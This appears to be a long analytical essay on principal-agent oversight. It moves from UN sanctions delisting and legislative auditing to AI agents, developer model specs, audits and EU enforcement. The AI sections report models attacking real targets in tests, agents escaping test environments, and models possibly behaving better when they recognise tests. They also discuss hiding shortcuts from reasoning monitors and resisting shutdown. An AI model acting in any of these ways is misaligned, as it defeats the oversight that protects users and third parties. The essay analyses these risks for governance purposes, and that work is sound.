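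Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, resigned as Ombudsperson effective 1 October 2025, according to the office's 2025 report. He had warned the year before that nobody would protect the staff's independence in the gap between Ombudspersons. The office's current mandate runs until June 2027. It covers only this list, so people on other UN sanctions lists must still apply to the focal point.

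The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) was needed because the committee had no chair to send its experts' latest report. A dispute over the Iran sanctions committee had delayed agreement on who should chair the Council's committees, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The al-Qaida committee has kept working, and removed seven entries in May 2026 and three more in October, according to the United Nations and Mr. Sanctions, a sanctions news site.

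The Council can also remove a name without the Ombudsperson. In November 2025 it took Syria's new president and interior minister off the list by resolution, as Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board records. The Council had good diplomatic reasons to remove them, but such reasons don't apply to most people on the list.

### Four dependencies

A right needs a forum that can enforce it. Kadi had a right to his property throughout, but seven years passed before a court enforced it against the EU.

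A forum needs a record of the evidence to review a decision. The EU judges could not examine evidence that governments had withheld, and the Ombudsperson has the same difficulty whenever a country does not reply. A court can rule against the side that produces no evidence, as the EU court did. This protects the petitioner, but it may also free someone whom the secret evidence would have condemned.

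Records are a safeguard only if someone checks them. The committee's list included dead people until the Council ordered a review. Similarly, American judges' declarations of their shares stayed in official files for years before a newspaper compared them with the judges' cases.

Findings need someone willing to act on them. Where that is doubtful, the principal can make findings take effect automatically. After 2011, a government that wanted to keep a name on the list against the Ombudsperson's advice had to act, whereas before it only had to withhold its consent. The WTO's members had similarly made its rulings hard to block, but the United States later found another way to stop them.

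A principal should spend its money on the safeguard most likely to fail. Suppose the flood-relief board breaks a rule, and the assembly corrects the breach only if the affected household can complain, the record is complete, somebody reads it, and somebody acts. If the chances of these are independent, at 90, 90, 20 and 90 per cent, the assembly corrects about 15 per cent of breaches. Making the record perfect raises that share only to about 16 per cent, while doubling the chance that somebody reads the record raises the share to about 29 per cent.

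In practice, each safeguard's chance of working depends on the others, which can help the principal. For example, a court demanded reasons, which led the Commission to ask the UN for them, so a stronger forum produced a better record.

### Several principals, little oversight

A complete set of safeguards can still fail if nobody finds it worthwhile to use them. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) models two legislative committees that both benefit from an agency's project. Only the agency knows what the project needs to cost. Either committee can pay for an audit that might reveal this, but both learn the result, so each would like the other to pay.

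Suppose the assembly has a finance committee and a housing committee, and each values knowing the true cost of the board's repairs at £10,000. The example leaves out the rewards that committees in Gailmard's model can offer the agency, but keeps the problem of who pays.

| Cost of an audit | Chance that it succeeds | Committees that audit | Joint gain after costs | Best possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
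| £6,000 | 50% | Neither | £0 | £4,000, with one audit |
| £2,400 | 50% | Both | £10,200 | £10,200, with two audits |
| £2,400 | 62% | One | £10,000 | £12,300, with two audits |

When an audit costs £6,000 but is worth an average of only £5,000 to the committee that pays for it, neither committee pays, even though one audit would be worth £10,000 to both committees together.

More surprisingly, better auditors leave the committees slightly worse off in the bottom row. When one audit has a 62 per cent chance of success, a second raises the chance to about 86 per cent. That increase is worth £2,356 to the committee considering the second audit, but the audit would cost it £2,400, so it relies on the other committee's audit. Gailmard shows that improved oversight can reduce the principals' joint welfare in this way.

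The two committees want exactly the same thing from the board, so disagreement isn't the problem. Publicity can help, since a committee may audit the board to get headlines, but it will then prefer subjects that make headlines. A surer remedy is for the assembly to pay for one auditor who works for both committees.

The seven countries that did not answer the Ombudsperson may partly fit this model. Every government benefits from an accurate list, but each has to do the work of searching its own files. They may, however, simply have wanted to protect their intelligence sources, a problem that joint funding would not solve.

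### When the principal wants the excess

Most of the safeguards assume that the principal would object if it knew what the agent was doing. But sometimes the principal knows and approves, or gave the order.

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications between Americans and people abroad without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The agency was obeying the president while going beyond what Congress had allowed. The administration secretly told a few leaders of Congress about the programme. After the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005, customers sued the phone companies that had helped. Congress responded in 2008 with the act that created Section 702, giving the companies immunity and authorising much of the surveillance.

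Congress was entitled to change the law. But a mandate does little to restrain an agent if the principal widens it after each breach, and the people whose messages the agency had already intercepted lost their best chance of a ruling. In such a case, rights protect outsiders only if the principal cannot cancel them retroactively.

Records and complaints also have to reach someone the principal does not control. In the Westminster housing case, the council's leaders had chosen the unlawful policy, so a complaint to the council would have been pointless. Local voters instead objected to the accounts before an auditor whom the council had not appointed and who could take the matter further. The UN's committee was even closer to its principal, because the same 15 governments sat on both. The strongest pressure for reform came from a court in Luxembourg that answered to neither the committee nor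 its principal.

### Too many procedures

Nicholas Bagley, an American law professor, thinks the United States has the opposite problem. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2021), an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he argues that agencies must now follow so many procedures that they struggle to do their jobs. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required fairly little. Courts later read new duties into it, and Congress exposed more decisions to lawsuits. President Reagan then required White House approval for major rules, President Clinton kept that requirement, and Congress passed more procedural laws in the 1990s. Each addition was a response to a worry about government power, and most remain in place.

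Lawyers often defend a procedure by saying it makes the public trust the agency. Bagley replies that nobody can disprove this. Even a useless procedure might show the public that officials are conscientious, and a more burdensome one might show it better, so the burden becomes an argument for the procedure. He thinks trust depends more on whether an agency is capable, prompt and fair. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without notice and comment and with little court supervision, yet it had a 69 per cent favourability rating when he wrote.

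But popularity is weak evidence that an agent keeps to its mandate. Bagley also notes that 51 per cent of Americans still had confidence in the police after the Black Lives Matter protests of summer 2020, although police departments face few administrative procedures. A police force can have most people's support and still exceed its powers against the rest. The evidence that procedure paralyses agencies is also mixed, since Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found little sign of widespread paralysis in decades of federal rules.

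Bagley is more convincing on capture, the power of small, well-organised groups to bend an agency's decisions at the public's expense. He argues that adding procedure, the usual remedy, can make capture worse. A procedure open to anyone tends to favour those who have the resources to use it often. Doctors, for example, influenced Medicare's fee schedule through an open invitation to comment.

His argument supports fewer, better-aimed checks rather than none. Suppose the assembly requires a second signature on all 2,000 of the flood-relief board's grants, and each signature takes £40 of staff time. The signatures cost £80,000 in total, and if they stop four wrongful grants of £9,000 each, they save only £36,000. But if three of those four are among the 200 grants that involve a builder with links to a board member, requiring a second signature on those 200 alone costs £8,000 and saves £27,000.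 A small random audit of the other 1,800 would stop the board from assuming it could safely abuse them.

Requiring extra signatures may also make the existing ones less reliable. If six people have to approve a grant, each can assume that another has read the file, so the assembly can't be sure that anyone has, despite the time spent on six approvals.

Safeguards for the UN list need to be selected in the same way. Another layer of review after the Ombudsperson's report would lengthen a process that already takes more than a year. Requiring governments to hand over their evidence when they propose a name would add work at the start but remove the main cause of difficulty later.

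### Guarding the guardians

Auditors, tribunals and ombudspersons are agents too, and somebody has to protect them from the people they oversee and keep them within their own mandates. Many newer constitutions, including those of South Africa and Kenya, create electoral commissions, auditors and anti-corruption bodies outside the three traditional branches of government.

The constitutional scholar Tarunabh Khaitan calls some of these bodies guarantor institutions. Each exists to uphold a particular constitutional rule that powerful people want to break and are able to. A governing party often wants to tilt the next election in its favour, so neither ministers nor the parliament they control can credibly promise to keep it fair. Judges are more independent, but they cannot compile a voters' register or count ballots. Keeping elections fair therefore requires a body with its own staff and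 expertise.

Khaitan argues that such a body should be independent of those who would gain from breaking the rule and accountable to those who would gain from keeping it. For an electoral commission, that means independence from the governing party and a say for opposition parties in appointments. The constitution should also make the body hard to abolish. An ordinary statute gives much weaker protection, as President Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general showed. A guardian that the governing party has captured may be worse than none, because its approval makes a breach look legitimate.

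Mark Tushnet makes a similar case in *The new fourth branch* (2021), but warns against expecting too much of these institutions. His case studies of anti-corruption work, election management and audit include bodies that failed to protect democracy and others that damaged it. His anti-corruption examples, South Africa and Brazil, went wrong in opposite ways.

South Africa's Scorpions, a unit of the national prosecuting authority, investigated senior politicians, including Jacob Zuma. In December 2007 the governing African National Congress elected Zuma as its leader and resolved at the same conference to disband the unit. The following year parliament voted to disband the Scorpions and put their successor inside the police. In 2011 the Constitutional Court held, by five votes to four, that the successor was not independent enough and ordered parliament to correct the law, but by then the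 Scorpions no longer existed.

In Brazil the investigators had plenty of independence. Operation Car Wash, which began in 2014, exposed enormous bribes at the state oil company and sent powerful people to prison. Its best-known judge, Sergio Moro, convicted the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in 2017. After an appeal court upheld the conviction, Lula could not run in the 2018 election, though he was leading the polls. Jair Bolsonaro won and made Moro his justice minister. Leaked messages published in 2019 indicated that Moro had been advising the prosecutors while he was judging their case. The Supreme Court did not annul Lula's convictions or rule that Moro had been biased until 2021, more than two years into Bolsonaro's presidency.

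## AI systems and their developers as agents with a mandate

Suppose the flood-relief board gives an AI agent the job of sorting applications, ordering surveys and paying builders. The board acts for the regional assembly, and the AI agent acts for the board. The company that developed the AI model shapes how it behaves but takes no orders from the board or the assembly. Developers also have their own mandates, which come from the laws that govern them and, in OpenAI's case, from a charity's purpose.

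### Duties that carry over from human agents

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines AI agents using the economics of delegation and the common law of agency, the judge-made rules on people who act for others. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the website, the goods or the sales methods. A human agent would have to fill the same gaps, and the law has rules for filling them.

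| Duty of a human agent | What the board's AI agent would do | What makes it harder for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the principal material facts | Report that two rival quotations came from the same address | Researchers cannot reliably establish what a model "knows" |
| Interpret instructions reasonably, and ask if in doubt | Ask whether "homes" includes houseboats | An agent that asks about everything saves nobody any time |
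| Be loyal to the principal | Choose builders on merit, even if one of them pays the developer for referrals | A business with its own interests trained the model |
| Appoint subagents only with consent or in an emergency | Ask before handing the surveys to another AI system | An AI agent can create many helpers quickly, and each can fail in its own way |

Loyalty is the hardest of these to transfer. The law assumes that a human agent will be tempted to put their own interests first. Early in 2025 Kolt saw only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but noted that they can still fail the user, for example by using confidential information to train new models. One possible remedy is a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. Like the strict rule for trustees, this would spare the user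 from having to prove a bad motive. But the remedy depends on accurate explanations, and Kolt notes that whether AI agents accurately report what they know is an open scientific question.

### Tools that need an agent with something to lose

The usual ways of making people keep these duties carry over much less well to AI agents. A principal can offer a human agent a share of the profits, threaten a fine, or damage the agent's reputation. An AI agent has no savings or career to protect. If an agent cannot feel a penalty, the penalty factor in the deterrence condition is zero, so no amount of auditing will deter it.

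A developer could try to train a model to value having its own money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. A model that valued its own freedom might also resist shutdown, one of the few sanctions that would otherwise work.

AI agents are difficult to monitor because they can make decisions faster than people can check them. If the board's AI agent decides 2,000 applications in an hour and a clerk needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 333 hours of clerks' time, so the agent saves the board little or no work. A second AI system can do the checking, but it may share the first one's faults. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of breaches, two monitors whose mistakes are unrelated together miss 1 per cent, but two copies of the same model that make the same mistakes still miss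 10 per cent.

Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem, because AI agents often fail through lack of competence rather than bad motives. This fits some well-known failures, such as Anthropic's 2025 trial in which a model was authorised to run a small office shop but did the job badly, selling goods at a loss and letting customers talk it into stocking tungsten cubes. The argument fits less well when a very capable model pursues its task beyond what its testers intended.

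Penalties still work on the people and companies behind an AI agent, because a company that has to honour its chatbot's promises has a good reason to check them. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

### Limits built into software

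Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to list the harms to avoid, then ask which software engineering tools would prevent them. They think it a mistake to look for a machine equivalent of the fine or the bonus. Their main tool is the application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program will accept from another. If the bank's API accepts only payments of up to £20,000 to registered builders, the board's AI agent cannot pay £30,000, even without the threat of a penalty.

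They point out that American online retail, with sales of more than $1 trillion, already relies on such arrangements to verify transactions and limit what automated programs can do. They would also have developers include the duties of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest in the training that shapes a model's behaviour. They criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals, because agency law also protects third parties who deal with an agent.

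Desai and Riedl are right that a limit in the bank's software is better than a penalty that the agent cannot feel. But an API controls only the requests that pass through it. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser as a person would, so a website might not detect that it was software. An API also does little to stop an agent from using a power it really has for the wrong purpose. For example, if the AI agent pays eligible households in the chair's street first, every payment will be within the bank's limits.

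### A credential for an AI agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that an AI agent could carry as proof of its mandate. The user authorises the agent with a cryptographic signature. A website, such as a bank's or a shop's, can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do.

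| Entry | What the board's credential might contain |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the agent | The flood-relief board, with its clerk's signature |
| Which agent | The model, its version and its known weaknesses, such as being unable to read video |
| For what | Paying registered builders for approved repairs |
| Within what limits | Homes in Eastmere, and no more than £20,000 for each household |
| Until when | 31 March, or earlier if the board cancels it |

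The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar. OpenID Connect's identity tokens already include an expiry time, so a time limit would not require a new mechanism.

South and colleagues propose that the booking service store the user's credit card and enforce the spending limit, so that the limit holds even if an attacker tricks the AI agent with text hidden in a web page. If the user instead typed the card number and limits into the agent's instructions, the limits would hold only if the model followed them.

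The entry for weaknesses matters because services make assumptions about whoever logs in. In one example, a doctor's AI agent enters a patient-records website with the doctor's ordinary login. The records include a specialist's video, which the agent cannot process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard warning that the doctor overlooks. If the agent had used a credential that listed this weakness, the website could have asked for a human to review the video.

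Somebody still has to write the limits precisely enough for a computer to apply them. South and colleagues suggest a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into access rules. But "reasonable repairs" is a standard, and the bank's software needs a rule, such as a list of repairs or a maximum price. The board would face the same trade-off as with its 30-centimetre rule, because any list will leave out some sensible repairs.

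### Whether a website must let the agent in

Even a perfect credential is useless on a website that blocks AI agents. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether people may use an AI agent in their own online accounts.

If the website's operator decides, it can protect its systems and other people's data, but it can also shut out an agent that threatens its business. Users and AI companies that foresee this will invest less in making agents work well there. If the user decides, this problem is smaller, but the agent's developer will take too little care because it bears only part of the harm when the agent overloads the website or exposes a stranger's messages.

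Zhang and Xu favour a compromise in which a website must admit agents that have passed an independent standard and may refuse all others. To pass, an agent would need the user's explicit and revocable permission, keep auditable records, and take only the data its task required. In their simulations, this compromise can do better than giving either side full control, though the simulations illustrate the model rather than measure any real dispute. The compromise also depends on an honest certifier, so it faces the same difficulties as choosing and paying an auditor.

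### Cancelling a mandate and stopping a machine

An assembly that dismisses a human agent expects the person to stop work, but a customer who dismisses an AI agent may be unable to stop it, because the company that runs the software may hold that power. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes cancelling an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for the principal, from shutting it down, which ends its operation.

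In Eastmere, the board could cancel the credential at noon and the bank would refuse payments from then on, but the AI agent and any helpers it had created might keep emailing builders after that. The board therefore needs a promise from the company to stop the agent on request, and a list of the agent's helpers so that it can cancel their credentials too.

### The developer's written instructions

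The board's instructions are only part of the AI agent's mandate. Before the board buys the system, the developer trains it towards a written account of how it should behave.

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build products on its models give directions within them, and users direct the work within both. The document's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not cover.

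Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models in September (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes how the code ranks a model's duties.

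| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries | Human control, ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task |
| When a limit blocks the task | Do not get round it by delegating or acting indirectly | Fail the task rather than work around the rules |
| Shutdown | Support it | Accept it |
| Use so far | Current models do not yet fully meet it | Not yet part of training; a revised version is due to guide models from 2027 |

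Suppose the board tells its AI agent to pay every household in Mill Lane by Friday, and one repair costs £23,000. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent has to leave that household unpaid and report the problem. OpenAI's document leads to much the same result, because splitting the bill into two payments would evade the ceiling. The main difference is probably in how they treat doubtful cases. A model whose first duty is to serve people's intentions can more easily conclude that the board would want the household paid. Microsoft's ranking makes that conclusion harder to reach, but will also leave more work unfinished.

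The details of the Model Spec matter as much as the ranking. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the duty to control side effects had moved from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where the user can. Side effects often fall on other people, so a user who overrides the duty may now be waiving a protection that benefits somebody else. The practical change may be small, because users could already authorise a good deal. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases.

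OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. This limit is sensible because an AI agent could use so broad a goal to justify almost any action outside its mandate.

Neither document proves anything about how models behave. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully meet the new version of its Model Spec and is looking for training methods that would help.

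### When the instructions are wrong

A principal can also misinform an AI agent about where it is working. Suppose a tester asks an agent to break into a computer system and tells it that everything it can reach is simulated, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet.

The tester has misdescribed the mandate. A locksmith who opens a house for a client claiming to own it has a decent excuse, but a weaker one after seeing a stranger's family photographs in the hall. An AI agent that finds a real company's customer records has had a similar warning and should stop and ask.

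OpenAI's new Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, tells models in this situation to treat side effects as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when the task looks like a simulation or the instructions describe it as one. Mowshowitz points out that the rule ought to cover all effects, since the direct effects of a break-in do as much harm. The rule also fails if the person running the test mistakenly tells the model not to treat side effects as real.

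A correct description may not be enough either. In July 2026 an Anthropic model attacked a real target during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model, asked separately, often answered that attacking would be harmful. The original test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the system differed somewhat from the one ordinary users would have met. The result is still a strong argument for putting the limit outside the model, because a test computer with no route to the internet cannot reach a real company, whatever the model believes.

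### Keeping the written reasoning honest

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for misconduct. This written reasoning is an AI agent's closest equivalent to the board's record of reasons. A developer that finds a plan to take a shortcut in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise the reasoning as well as the shortcut.

Suppose the flood-relief board cut an inspector's pay for every doubt in their notes. The inspector would soon record fewer doubts, but the measurements would be no better. Similarly, a model penalized in training for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning could learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

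This risk complicates the claim that penalties do not work on AI. Penalties can work during training, when they change the model itself, but they may teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. A developer that wants an honest record therefore has reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that it must sometimes let reasoning that plainly describes misconduct go unpenalised and correct the conduct another way.

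### Auditing the developers

The board can set limits for its AI agent, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model or what happened in its tests. Auditors would examine both under two new American arrangements.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under a voluntary White House arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

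| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | State law | Voluntary commitment |
| Start | Annual audits from 2028 | Auditors hired by the end of 2026 |
| Auditor | Must be independent | The company hires its own |

In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported far more truthfully once factories stopped choosing and paying them and engineers repeated some of their measurements. The White House accord lets companies hire their own auditors, so an auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing a rich client. The Illinois law is stronger because a legislature enacted it. But a requirement that auditors be independent will achieve little if it only stops them from owning shares in the developer, since an auditor without shares may still want the developer to renew its contract.

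The auditors also need minimum standards for the companies' internal controls to audit against. These are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until then, each company has a good deal of influence over what its own auditor will examine.

A state could follow the Gujarat model more closely by collecting a fee from every large developer, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests without warning. Random assignment would be harder than it was for factories, because there are only a few developers and probably not many people who can examine their models well. Developers would also worry about an auditor who had worked for a competitor the previous year. Strict confidentiality and a gap between clients would reduce that risk but shrink the pool of auditors further.

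Repeating a test is less conclusive for an AI model than for equipment such as a chimney, because the model may behave better when it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replayed scenario but also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear whether the improvement is real. Auditors should therefore read records of ordinary use as well as running their own tests, and they need the developer's cooperation to get those records.

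### Europe's power over developers

An auditor can report that a developer has exceeded its limits, but somebody else has to decide the case and impose a penalty. The European Union has given much of that job to the European Commission. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

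A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. Unlike an AI agent, a company has reason to care about such a fine. The Commission both investigates and decides, which is a weakness, but a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission may soon make its first real use of these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems.

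If it does, the Commission's mandate will be in dispute. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer can reply that it intended a closed test, and the Commission can answer that the models entered the systems of real companies. Both readings are arguable, but if a developer could escape the rules by misconfiguring its test, it would have less incentive to configure it properly.

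### OpenAI's charitable purpose

Unlike most developers, OpenAI is also limited by a charitable purpose. It began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Because the mission is meant to benefit everyone, hardly anyone has a special claim that a court would hear. American law deals with this by making state attorneys general mainly responsible for holding charities to their purposes.

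In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its charity's control of the business. It dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a different reorganisation, on conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of major changes in governance.

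These conditions are useful because they turn a vague purpose into specific duties that an outsider can check. Their weakness was that all the foundation's directors except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board when the reorganisation took effect. A director who has approved a product launch at the company is badly placed to ask at the foundation whether the launch served humanity. The UN sanctions committee had the same defect, since the governments that supervised it were also its members.

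Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce the purpose by suing OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The case ended in the trial court without a decision on whether OpenAI had strayed from its purpose. For now, that question is mainly for two elected attorneys general to decide, and they depend on OpenAI for much of what they know about it.
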